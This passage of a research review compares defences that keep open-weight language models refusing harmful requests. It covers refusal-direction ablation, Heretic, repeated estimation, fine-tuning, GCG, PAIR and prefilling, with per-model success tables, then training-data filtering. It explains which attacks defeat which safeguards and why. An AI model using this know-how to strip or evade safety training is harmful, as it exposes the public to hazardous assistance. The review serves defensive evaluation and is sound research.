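Most of the defences look similar under ordinary ablation but very different under Heretic, which searches through many possible edits. ReFAT and LAT gave almost no protection against Heretic, while RepBend withstood it. The Triplet and Triplet-Adv results are harder to interpret, because the edits that Heretic found also changed those models' ordinary output considerably.

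Muhamed and colleagues then trained five other models themselves, using four of the defences. The table shows the success rate of ordinary ablation and repeats the Llama results for comparison.

| Model | None | Rerouting | RepBend | LAT | ReFAT | DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
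| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 4.2% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 59.2% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

Only DDO kept the rate below 10% on every model. It also did so on seven other models of up to 24 billion parameters, but the team tested no other defence on those.

Some of the zero rates of harmful answers after ablation are misleading. With rerouting, Yi complied with 50% of harmful requests when asked directly, up from 27% before the defence. Ablation then stopped it from giving harmful answers, but an attacker had no reason to ablate it. Yi with LAT also gave no harmful answers after ablation, but it scored only 1.0 out of 10 for conversation on MT-Bench.

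### Estimating the direction repeatedly

Muhamed and colleagues also let the attacker estimate and remove another direction after each edit, for up to eight rounds on Llama-3-8B. Each round took about two minutes on one GPU. They tested the version of DDO with eight groups of decoy neurons and a variant of it with further tuning.

The table shows the success rate after selected rounds and the highest rate in any round, since an attacker can stop at whichever round works best. The last column gives the edited model's MT-Bench score at that round.

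| Defence | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Highest | Conversation score at highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 47% | 63% | 69% | 73% (round 1) | 7.5 |
| RepBend | 4% | 21% | 43% | 58% | 58% (round 7) | 6.6 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 1% | 5% | 60% | 60% (round 7) | 3.5 |
| DDO | 0% | 28% | 65% | 49% | 65% (round 5) | 6.2 |
| Rerouting | 0% | 75% | 69% | 63% | 75% (round 3) | 7.1 |
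| DDO, further tuned | 0% | 31% | 52% | 66% | 75% (round 8) | 3.0 |

All of these defences held in the first round and failed later. Rerouting failed worst in practice, because by the third round the attacker had a model that complied as often as the undefended one and still conversed well.

The ranking of the other defences depends on how much damage an attacker will accept. Among edits that leave a conversation score of at least 6, the highest success rate is 75% for rerouting, 65% for DDO, 58% for RepBend and 52% for the further-tuned DDO. ReFAT's rate is zero because its conversation score fell from 7.4 to 2.5 after a single removal and never rose above 4.4 again. Lowering the threshold to 3 brings ReFAT's highest success rate back to 60%.

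The whole-number percentages suggest that the test used about 100 requests, in which case the seven-point gap between RepBend and DDO could easily be due to chance. The success rates also come from a single judge, LlamaGuard-2. Dang and Ngo found that Llama Guard labelled most broken, repetitive answers as harmful, so the rates in later rounds may be too high.

Giving the attacker more requests for a single estimate did not help. In a separate test of DDO, ablation succeeded 7% of the time whether the attacker used 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests or 1,024 of each. The extra requests only made the estimate of the decoy more precise. Estimating again after an edit helps because the attacker is then measuring a model without the strongest decoy.

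### Why the verdicts on ReFAT differ

ReFAT held ordinary ablation to 4.4% on Llama-3-8B in one trial and ranked near the bottom in the other. The damage the attacks did to the model explains part of the difference. Muhamed and colleagues removed a separately estimated direction at every layer, which is a larger edit than removing one direction throughout, and did not first check whether the edited model still worked. The edit left the ReFAT model barely able to hold a conversation, and a model in that state gives few harmful answers whether or not its refusals have survived.

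Brugere and colleagues instead chose the edit that removed the most refusals while changing harmless output the least. Heretic makes a similar trade-off, and when both teams use it, their findings on ReFAT agree. Heretic succeeded 85.3% of the time on the published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B and gave an average harm score of 0.70 in the eight-model trial. Even ordinary ablation succeeded more than half the time on the ReFAT versions of Mistral and GLM-4.

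The two teams also tested different versions of ReFAT. Brugere and colleagues found no public code for it, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Their version refused 4–7% of harmless requests, whereas the published Llama version fully or partly refused 40% of a similar set. Their version also made prefilling more effective, raising the average harm score from 0.34 to 0.50. Prefilling does not edit the model, so the retraining seems to have weakened refusals that the models already had.

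The low ranking is therefore weak evidence against ReFAT as Yu and colleagues designed it, but better evidence that another developer may struggle to reproduce the method from its description. Poor settings alone don't seem to explain the result, because a search over 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B raised ReFAT's composite only from 0.29 to 0.40, still below the undefended model's.

### Why rerouting varies so much

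Rerouting's results were 1.1% on Llama-3-8B and 77.6% on Qwen3-8B in the same trial, with the same attacks and judges. Rerouting's designers had published the Llama version, while Muhamed and colleagues trained the Qwen version themselves, so the training differed as well as the model.

Rerouting also gave Qwen models almost no protection in the other trial. Harm after standard ablation was 0.80 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, with or without rerouting. Coherence, over-refusal and knowledge hardly changed either, which suggests that the default training barely altered these models.

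But the choice of model can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller comparison, Truong found no benefit from rerouting on Llama-3-8B. Its refusal score after ablation was 5.5 with rerouting and 5.7 without it, where higher is safer. Gemma-2-9B scored −16.0 in both cases, which agrees with the small effect on Gemma in the table above.

A single round of removal lowered the published Llama version's conversation score from 7.7 to 5.4, so some of its apparent protection may have come from broken answers rather than refusals. After the second round, the score recovered to 7.2 and the attack's success rate rose to 32%.

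Mistral-7B-v0.3 is the only model on which both teams tested these three defences. The table compares the results of ordinary ablation. One column gives an average harm score and the other a success rate, so only large differences are informative.

| Defence | Harm score, Brugere and colleagues | Success rate, Muhamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 86% |
| ReFAT | 0.59 | 58% |
| Rerouting | 0.01 | 35% |
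| LAT | 0.71 | 4% |

The teams agree about ReFAT on this model but got opposite results for rerouting and LAT. For each of these two defences, the version that resisted ablation better was also more damaged. The rerouted model with a harm score of 0.01 was coherent only 62% of the time, while the one on which ablation succeeded 35% of the time conversed about as well as the original. The more resistant LAT model fully answered 64% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 94% for the undefended model. The less resistant LAT model refused only 6% of harmless requests.

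The training settings explain at least some of this, because the more resistant LAT version was trained against disturbances up to twice as large. A name such as "LAT" or "rerouting" therefore covers a range of models, from barely changed to badly damaged, and a trial usually tests only one or two of them.

### How much tuning each defence received

Muhamed and colleagues tried three to five configurations of each trained defence on each model and kept the one that ablation defeated least often. This rule can select a model that refuses everything. The LAT version of Qwen3-8B, for example, fully answered none of the harmless requests that look dangerous.

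DDO was tried in 30 configurations per model, and those that greatly reduced compliance with harmless requests were rejected where possible. This gave DDO more attempts and a better selection rule. The extra attempts partly reflect a real advantage of the method, because one DDO run takes about two minutes, compared with 1 to 15 hours for the trained defences. Thirty runs take about an hour, not counting the time needed to test each result.

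Brugere and colleagues ran every defence with default settings, which is simple but not always fair. ART's published learning rate was meant for training the whole model, but they trained it through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights. They note that this rate is too low for an adapter, but they raised it on only two of the eight models. ART's composite averaged 0.18 above no defence on those two models and 0.06 above on the other six, so its overall ranking may be too low.

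A search for better settings for five of the defences on Qwen2.5-7B, with the same budget for each, produced best composite scores of 0.95 for INSEP, 0.76 for rerouting, 0.74 for AMRA, 0.73 for ART and 0.40 for ReFAT. Each score comes from a single run, and the search did not include LAT or Booster.

Rerouting's composite rose by 0.30 in this search, but the winning version remained highly vulnerable to standard ablation, which gave a harm score of 0.824. The search had measured harm only under the corrected edit and prefilling, and the winning version resisted both. Using the standard ablation score in the composite gives a worst-case score of (1 − 0.824) × 0.935 × 0.995 = 0.16, compared with the average of 0.76.

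### Differences in judging

The teams used different requests and judges. Brugere and colleagues averaged the scores of one small classifier, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. In their main tests, Muhamed and colleagues averaged the verdicts of three judges, including StrongREJECT run on GPT-4o. These choices could easily shift a result by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one for LAT on Mistral.

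They could matter more for DDO's perfect result on that model. A search for refusal phrases found that the undefended Mistral refused 58% of harmful requests, and the judges found that it complied with 41%, which together account for nearly every answer. With DDO, before any attack, the model refused 18% and complied with 6%. The two measurements may have used different requests, but these low figures suggest that many of its answers were neither clear refusals nor harmful help. Someone would need to read the answers to find out whether the decoys had preserved refusal or made the model evasive.

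### INSEP and DDO have not met

Neither trial includes the other team's defence. Brugere and colleagues ran their tests before Muhamed and colleagues released DDO, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test INSEP. The larger trial also omits RepBend, the strongest of the trained defences against Heretic and repeated estimation.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from three models on which both teams tested their own defence against ordinary ablation. INSEP's harm scores were 0.05 on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.03 on Qwen3-14B and 0.32 on Mistral-7B. The attack success rates against DDO were 6%, 7% and 0% on the same models. The results are similar on the two Qwen models, and the questions about judging apply to the Mistral-7B result.

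Independent retests would be especially useful because designers' results have been a poor guide. In Truong's comparison, AMRA gave Llama-3-8B the highest refusal score after ablation of any defence tested, but in the eight-model trial it had the lowest average composite score. Both trials are independent retests of the older defences, but the evidence for INSEP and DDO still comes from their designers' experiments. Russinovich cites the 65% success rate against DDO but takes it from the original paper.

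A newer defence, *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), corrupts the refusal signal at one layer, where an attacker would measure it, and repairs it at the next. The paper reports 200 trials of Heretic on each of four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, and counts only edits that changed ordinary behaviour very little. The lowest refusal rate Heretic reached averaged 16% without the defence and 72% with it. Heretic estimated refusal directions in its normal way, so the result doesn't show what an attacker could do with a method adapted to the defence.

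Retests should also use newer models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent releases, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, with their predecessors and finds that refusal has not become uniformly harder to remove. A defence's results on Llama 3 or Qwen2.5 may therefore not hold for these newer models.

The most important missing test is of INSEP under repeated estimation. Brugere and colleagues estimated directions from the defended model, but they did not repeat the estimate after each edit or optimise a new direction against the defence. INSEP might do better than the other defences because it trains the model to leave little difference between the group averages at any layer, so later estimates could be mostly noise. But the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and removing one direction might make that distinction measurable to the attacker. INSEP's low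 harm scores don't settle this, because rerouting and DDO also held ablation to 0% in the first round.

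## Whether surviving ablation predicts surviving other attacks

Nearly all the attacks in these trials remove refusal directions. Attackers can also fine-tune the model if they have its weights, or reword a request even without them. A developer who has tested a safeguard only against ablation therefore needs to know how well the result predicts resistance to those attacks.

Two large studies of tampering show how well surviving one kind of attack predicts surviving another, but neither included refusal ablation. Smaller experiments provide better evidence because they tested the same defended models against ablation and against fine-tuning or prompt attacks.

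### Eleven attacks on unlearned models

A search over prompts finds only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, so Che and colleagues asked whether tampering with a model could reveal how it would respond to untried prompts. Most of their models had gone through unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved each model at eight points during training, and added one published model, for 65 in total.

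Five of the 11 attacks work through prompts. The other six are tampering attacks. One disturbs the model's embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer), one disturbs its activations at a later layer, one deletes its least important weights, and three fine-tune the model, in one case only on harmless text.

They measured each attack by how much it raised the model's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large set of results. Three components explained 89% of the variation in the attacks' success. If the 11 attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, any three components would have explained only 3/11, or 27%. Many of the attacks therefore seem to exploit the same weaknesses.

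The overlap is strongest among the prompt attacks, whose results correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. Some of the overlap may come from the choice of models. The 65 models include some from eight stages of each training run, and a model at an early stage has forgotten little, so no attack can recover much from it. Che and colleagues gave such models less weight, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

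Several tampering attacks did help predict how well prompt attacks would work. Disturbing the embeddings or activations, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on harmless text all tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to prompts. Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks could do, because the better of two versions did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

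The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, but most of the correlations were weaker. Tampering results also poorly predicted how the models did on a different biology test, so they may help predict the results of new attacks but not of new tasks.

### How quickly unlearning came undone

The original Llama model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After unlearning, the best model from each of the eight methods scored between 24% and 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The strongest tampering attack raised seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71%. The eighth, trained with TAR, rose only to 36%, but it could barely hold a conversation even before the attack.

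Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 16 training steps, although their listed settings include some runs of 25 or 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The models could hardly have learned hazardous biology from so little harmless text, so they must have kept much of the knowledge they appeared to have lost.

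### Nine models trained to refuse or comply

The other nine models in the study, all versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are more relevant to refusal. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth was trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight refusing models. But Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of those prompt attacks, and nine models are too few to show whether one exists. Tampering success did correlate with the success of a stronger, commercial multi-turn attack.

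Three components explained 96% of the variation here. This is less impressive than the 89% for the unlearned models, because results from nine models can have at most eight components.

These experiments support using fine-tuning, but not ablation, as a cautious test. Their closest attack to ablation disturbs activations, but like the simulated attacker in LAT, it can make only changes of limited size. Ablation would also have had little to remove from the 65 unlearned models, because they give wrong answers instead of refusing.

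Brugere and colleagues cite the study by Che and colleagues when they explain their choice of attacks, arguing that tampering gives conservative estimates of a model's worst behaviour. But Che and colleagues ran none of those attacks.

### TamperBench

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight of their nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning, and the ninth optimises embeddings. They say their software can also ablate refusal directions, but they did not include ablation in the comparison.

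The researchers tried 40 settings for each fine-tuning attack on each model. They kept the setting that produced the highest harm score (on a scale from 0 to 1) without lowering the model's score on a hard general knowledge test by more than a tenth. This limit excludes attacks that make a model compliant but useless. Without it, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74 on every model. For undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest harm score was between 0.86 and 0.90. The strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples that each include a jailbreak prompt. In a smaller test, harmful fine-tuning gave scores of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B, so these larger models were no safer.

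Some small models scored lower, but mainly because their answers were worse. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model refused 12% of harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter one refused 10%, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

The 21 models include published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences that Muhamed and colleagues tested against ablation. Rerouting, ReFAT, LAT and Triplet all greatly reduced the success of ordinary ablation in those tests. After the malicious attacks in TamperBench, models with these four defences refused about 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The contrast is clearest for ReFAT, which simulates ablation during training but gave no visible protection against fine-tuning.

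TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, was the only defence of the five to preserve many refusals, at 38%. But the TAR model scored 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The TAR model's worst harm score was still about 0.76.

Surviving a weak attack doesn't even predict surviving a stronger attack of the same kind. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster, another defence against fine-tuning, to withstand an attack with at most 64 training steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, every defence they tuned this way had a score of at least 0.82.

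### Ablation and fine-tuning on the same models

Brugere and colleagues compared fine-tuning and ablation attacks on versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They fine-tuned each version for 100 steps on harmful examples and, separately, attacked it with their ablation methods. The table shows harm scores averaged over three training runs, with the ablation scores taken from the most successful method against each defence.

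| Defence | After fine-tuning | After the worst ablation |
|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| ART | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| INSEP | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Rerouting | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| AMRA | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| ReFAT | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Booster | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.83 |

After fine-tuning, every defence scored within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four of the seven did worse. Under ablation, the same defences ranged from 0.00 to 0.70. LAT had the lowest score after ablation and the highest after fine-tuning, although its low ablation score came from refusing everything. Among the other defences, ART did best under ablation but was slightly worse than the undefended model after fine-tuning.

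The experiment used only one small model, and the fine-tuning was strong enough to defeat every defence. The scores were so close together that there was almost no difference between defences to predict. A milder attack might have separated them, as it did for Booster in TamperBench. Surviving ablation did not protect these models against strong fine-tuning, but the two kinds of resistance may still be related when the fine-tuning is weaker.

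Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main trials because it defeated every defence and so didn't distinguish between them. That makes sense for ranking defences against ablation, but for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, fine-tuning's success against every defence is the most important result in the table.

Kuo and colleagues also tested defences against harmful fine-tuning, and combined them with ART, which trains against ablation. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. RepNoise and Vaccine are meant to make harmful fine-tuning less effective, while SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. The table shows attack success rates.

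| Defence | Fine-tuning | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

The ablation figures again count an attack as successful if any of many edits worked, so they can't be set against the other column to tell which attack is stronger, but the defences can be compared within each column.

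TAR gave the most protection against fine-tuning of any single defence, but ablation still succeeded 83% of the time. ART reduced the success of ablation but not of fine-tuning. Combining the two kept most of the benefit of each. Combining SEAM with ART worked less well, because SEAM weakened ART's protection against ablation.

Even the best combination left the model open to both attacks. In a separate test by Kuo and colleagues, TAR lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. The fine-tuning results may also overstate the protection, since nine tenths of the training examples were harmless. In TamperBench, where attackers could train only on harmful examples, TAR gave much less protection.

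### Why fine-tuning gets around these defences

A defence can stop ablation without stopping fine-tuning. In the invented model from earlier, three directions each contribute 4 towards a refusal threshold of 5, so an attacker using ablation has to remove at least two of them. Fine-tuning can leave all three in place and raise the threshold to 13, above their total of 12, so that the model never refuses.

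Hiding the refusal directions doesn't protect against fine-tuning either. DDO and INSEP spoil the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, but fine-tuning doesn't need one. The attacker supplies examples of the desired answers, and training changes the weights to make those answers more likely.

A defence against fine-tuning can fail under ablation for a similar reason. TAR's training simulates an attacker who changes the weights in many small steps. Ablation makes one large change of a different kind, which the simulation may not have included.

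### Optimised prompts and persuasive ones

Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the defences in their trial also stop attacks that leave the model unedited. One attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Another, PAIR, has a second language model reword the request repeatedly until the target complies. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B, alongside the earlier ablation results.

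| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Heretic | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 27.7% | 55.1% |
| Triplet | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 39.8% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.8% |
| DDO | 1.8% | 18.0% | 1.7% | 37.5% |
| Rerouting | 1.1% | 24.0% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| Triplet-Adv | 7.7% | 30.0% | 22.2% | 43.6% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | 8.0% | 34.6% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 30.6% | 30.0% |

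Five of the seven defences reduced GCG's success rate to 8% or less, but none reduced PAIR's below 30%. ReFAT and LAT have two of the lowest PAIR figures, though they also refuse many harmless requests that look dangerous, so their low figures may come from refusing more requests in general.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that GCG works by suppressing the same refusal signal that ablation removes, while PAIR changes what the request appears to mean. If the model no longer recognises a request as harmful, protecting the refusal signal won't help. If GCG does work this way, ReFAT should defend against it, because it trains a model to refuse without that signal. But GCG succeeded slightly more often on the ReFAT model than on the undefended model.

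Results against ordinary ablation were a poor predictor of which defences would stop GCG. Triplet, for example, did worst against ablation and best against GCG. Heretic results were a much better predictor. They rank the defences in the same order as GCG results, except that LAT and Triplet-Adv swap places. This may be because Heretic and GCG both search for an attack that works on the particular model, whereas ordinary ablation follows a fixed procedure.

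This pattern comes from seven defences on one model, and nobody predicted it. A variant of DDO that corrects for over-refusal fits it less well, because it did slightly worse than plain DDO against Heretic, at 22.3%, and slightly better against GCG, at 0.4%. Anyone who wants to use Heretic to predict the success of optimised prompts should first check the pattern on other models.

The success rate of ordinary ablation would have served as an upper limit on the risk from prompts only for the undefended model, where ablation succeeded 85% of the time and PAIR 55%. On all seven defended models, PAIR succeeded more often than ordinary ablation. With rerouting, a developer who relied on the ablation result of 1% would have missed an attack that worked 32% of the time and needed no access to the weights.

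A defence can even make a model more vulnerable to ordinary prompts. The Triplet-Adv model complied with 25.6% of harmful requests that used no attack, compared with 3.8% for the undefended model. Human-written jailbreak prompts worked 20.9% of the time on the Triplet-Adv model and 2.9% of the time on the undefended one.

### Prefilling

Prefilling also leaves the weights unedited. In the eight-model trial by Brugere and colleagues, six of the seven defences ranked in nearly the same order under standard ablation and prefilling. The exception was LAT, whose average harm score was 0.44 after standard ablation and less than 0.01 after prefilling.

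Their tests of INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B suggest how the two kinds of resistance may be connected. The table shows harm scores when they trained the defence without one of its terms.

| Version | Standard ablation | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Without training against prefilling | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Without reducing separability | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| No defence | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Training against prefilling also made the model harder to ablate, since leaving it out raised the harm score after ablation from 0.05 to 0.27. But the version trained without the separability term was still vulnerable to ablation, even though it resisted prefilling almost completely. A tester who tried only prefilling would have rated it as highly as the full defence.

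Kuo and colleagues found that training Gemma-3-1B with ART, which is meant to resist ablation, also gave some protection against prefilling, lowering that attack's success rate from 20% to 5%. But ablation and prefilling together succeeded 67% of the time.

### What ablation can stand in for

Ablation is a good first test of an open-weight model because it takes little compute and a clear failure makes further attacks unnecessary. A search such as Heretic takes more compute but finds failures that ordinary ablation misses.

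Passing an ablation test gives no assurance against fine-tuning or rewording, so a developer has to test for those separately. Fine-tuning is the more cautious test for a defended model, since it did more harm than the worst ablation on all seven defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On the undefended version, though, ablation gave a higher harm score than fine-tuning (0.83 versus 0.73).

Strong fine-tuning defeats nearly every defence, so testers learn little about how much work a defence adds for an attacker from a single result at full strength. They can learn more by varying the length of fine-tuning and the share of harmful examples, and reporting the harm at each strength. A defence that fails after 500 steps may still stop someone who would have given up after 50, and may prevent a well-meaning user from weakening the safeguards by accident.

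Ablation can often replace fine-tuning for measuring capability when refusal hides the knowledge, and it usually does less damage. It can't replace fine-tuning for a model that has gone through unlearning. Such a model may answer wrongly without refusing, so a tester who removed its refusal direction and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. Brief fine-tuning on harmless material from the same field is a better check. If that also recovers nothing, the model may lack the knowledge, perhaps because its developer filtered the subject out of the training data.

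## Safeguards that do not depend on refusal

Refusal ablation removes information from a model's activations and adds none, so it can't supply a fact the model never learned. If a model never learned how to make a particular poison, ablation will make it attempt an answer, but the answer will be wrong.

Removing refusals restores behaviour that a model already had, so an attacker who wants knowledge that was kept out of the model has to supply it. The developer then has to ask how much data, computing power and skill that takes.

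### Suppressed and absent knowledge

Knowledge is suppressed if it remains in the weights but something stops the model from using it, and absent if the model never acquired it. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two, because a model may score no better than guessing in either case.

Testers usually distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge by training the model briefly and measuring how fast it improves. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, fine-tuned each of their models on the same 512 passages about a restricted subject, roughly half a million tokens in total. A model that suppresses its knowledge should improve far more than such a small sample could teach it.

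The passages do teach the model something, though, so an improvement after training on unrelated text is clearer evidence of suppressed knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about hazardous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. Their filter has two stages. The first checked each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need the second stage. The second stage ran a small classifier on the others and removed those it labelled hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

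Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens in the main phase, then on 50 billion in a last phase with more instructional and specialised text. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the last. A milder filter used the classifier in the last phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

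O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, and the team had trained its unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. Because a high score could reflect good guessing, they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

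On the second test, the filtered models scored near chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models with circuit breakers, which here scrambled the activations for hazardous biology. Filtering caused no visible loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

The team then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with defences added after training. In experiments by Che and colleagues, fine-tuning undid unlearning within 16 steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. This is good evidence that circuit breakers had suppressed the knowledge and that filtering had largely kept it out.

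A more successful attack used optimised changes to the activations. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores on the second test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models a trick for answering multiple-choice questions.

### How much protection 10,000 steps gives

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs only about $50 in rented computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

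They expect the data to be the harder part. The proxy questions and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise to assemble. Nobody has measured how good the collection would have to be.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but fine-tuning the model and then supplying the abstract defeated every combination of defences they tried.

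This weakness may matter less for facts that anyone could find with a search tool. But a model might also help by finding the right papers and combining them. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, as Casper and colleagues point out in their 2026 review. A model that knows no virology might be at a similar disadvantage, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

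Filtering also suits some harms better than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works better for precise scientific facts, which come from a small set of documents, than for insults or compliance with harmful requests, which require no particular fact. Knowledge of offensive hacking is also hard to filter out because it overlaps so much with knowledge of defence.

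Results from released models are mixed too. Casper and colleagues cite a test that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the method failed or the filter was too narrow.

### Extensions in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

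A model trained on data with a subject filtered out can still learn to refuse questions about that subject, though this may depend on how the data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

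Filtering looked less durable in these experiments than in *Deep Ignorance*. To match the unfiltered model on medical articles, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as an unlearned model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on this by also suppressing the knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical articles each model then needed to match the unfiltered one.

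| Method | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

With suppression, attacking the larger model took 20 times as much fine-tuning. Suppression barely affected the model's performance on general text, though it did some damage on biology. The attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model had trained on. After the attack, the suppressed model was no better protected than the token-filtered one on medical exam questions.

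These counts are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered model, which had trained on educational web pages. A model can make some of that progress by learning the style of journal articles, but it needs to know the facts to answer the expert questions in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also smaller, so the unfiltered versions had less knowledge to match.

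Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that predict protein sequences, which developers typically release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. This lowered performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and hardly changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much bigger models. But most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker here doesn't face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hope for.

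Filtering also takes the knowledge away from legitimate researchers. Roland and colleagues address this by adding a small module for each restricted subject to every layer. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared parts of the model, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting the module left a model that behaved much like a filtered one and resisted brief fine-tuning about as well. A developer could serve the full model to vetted virologists and publish the weights without the module, since publishing the module too would remove the protection.

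### Training against simulated fine-tuning

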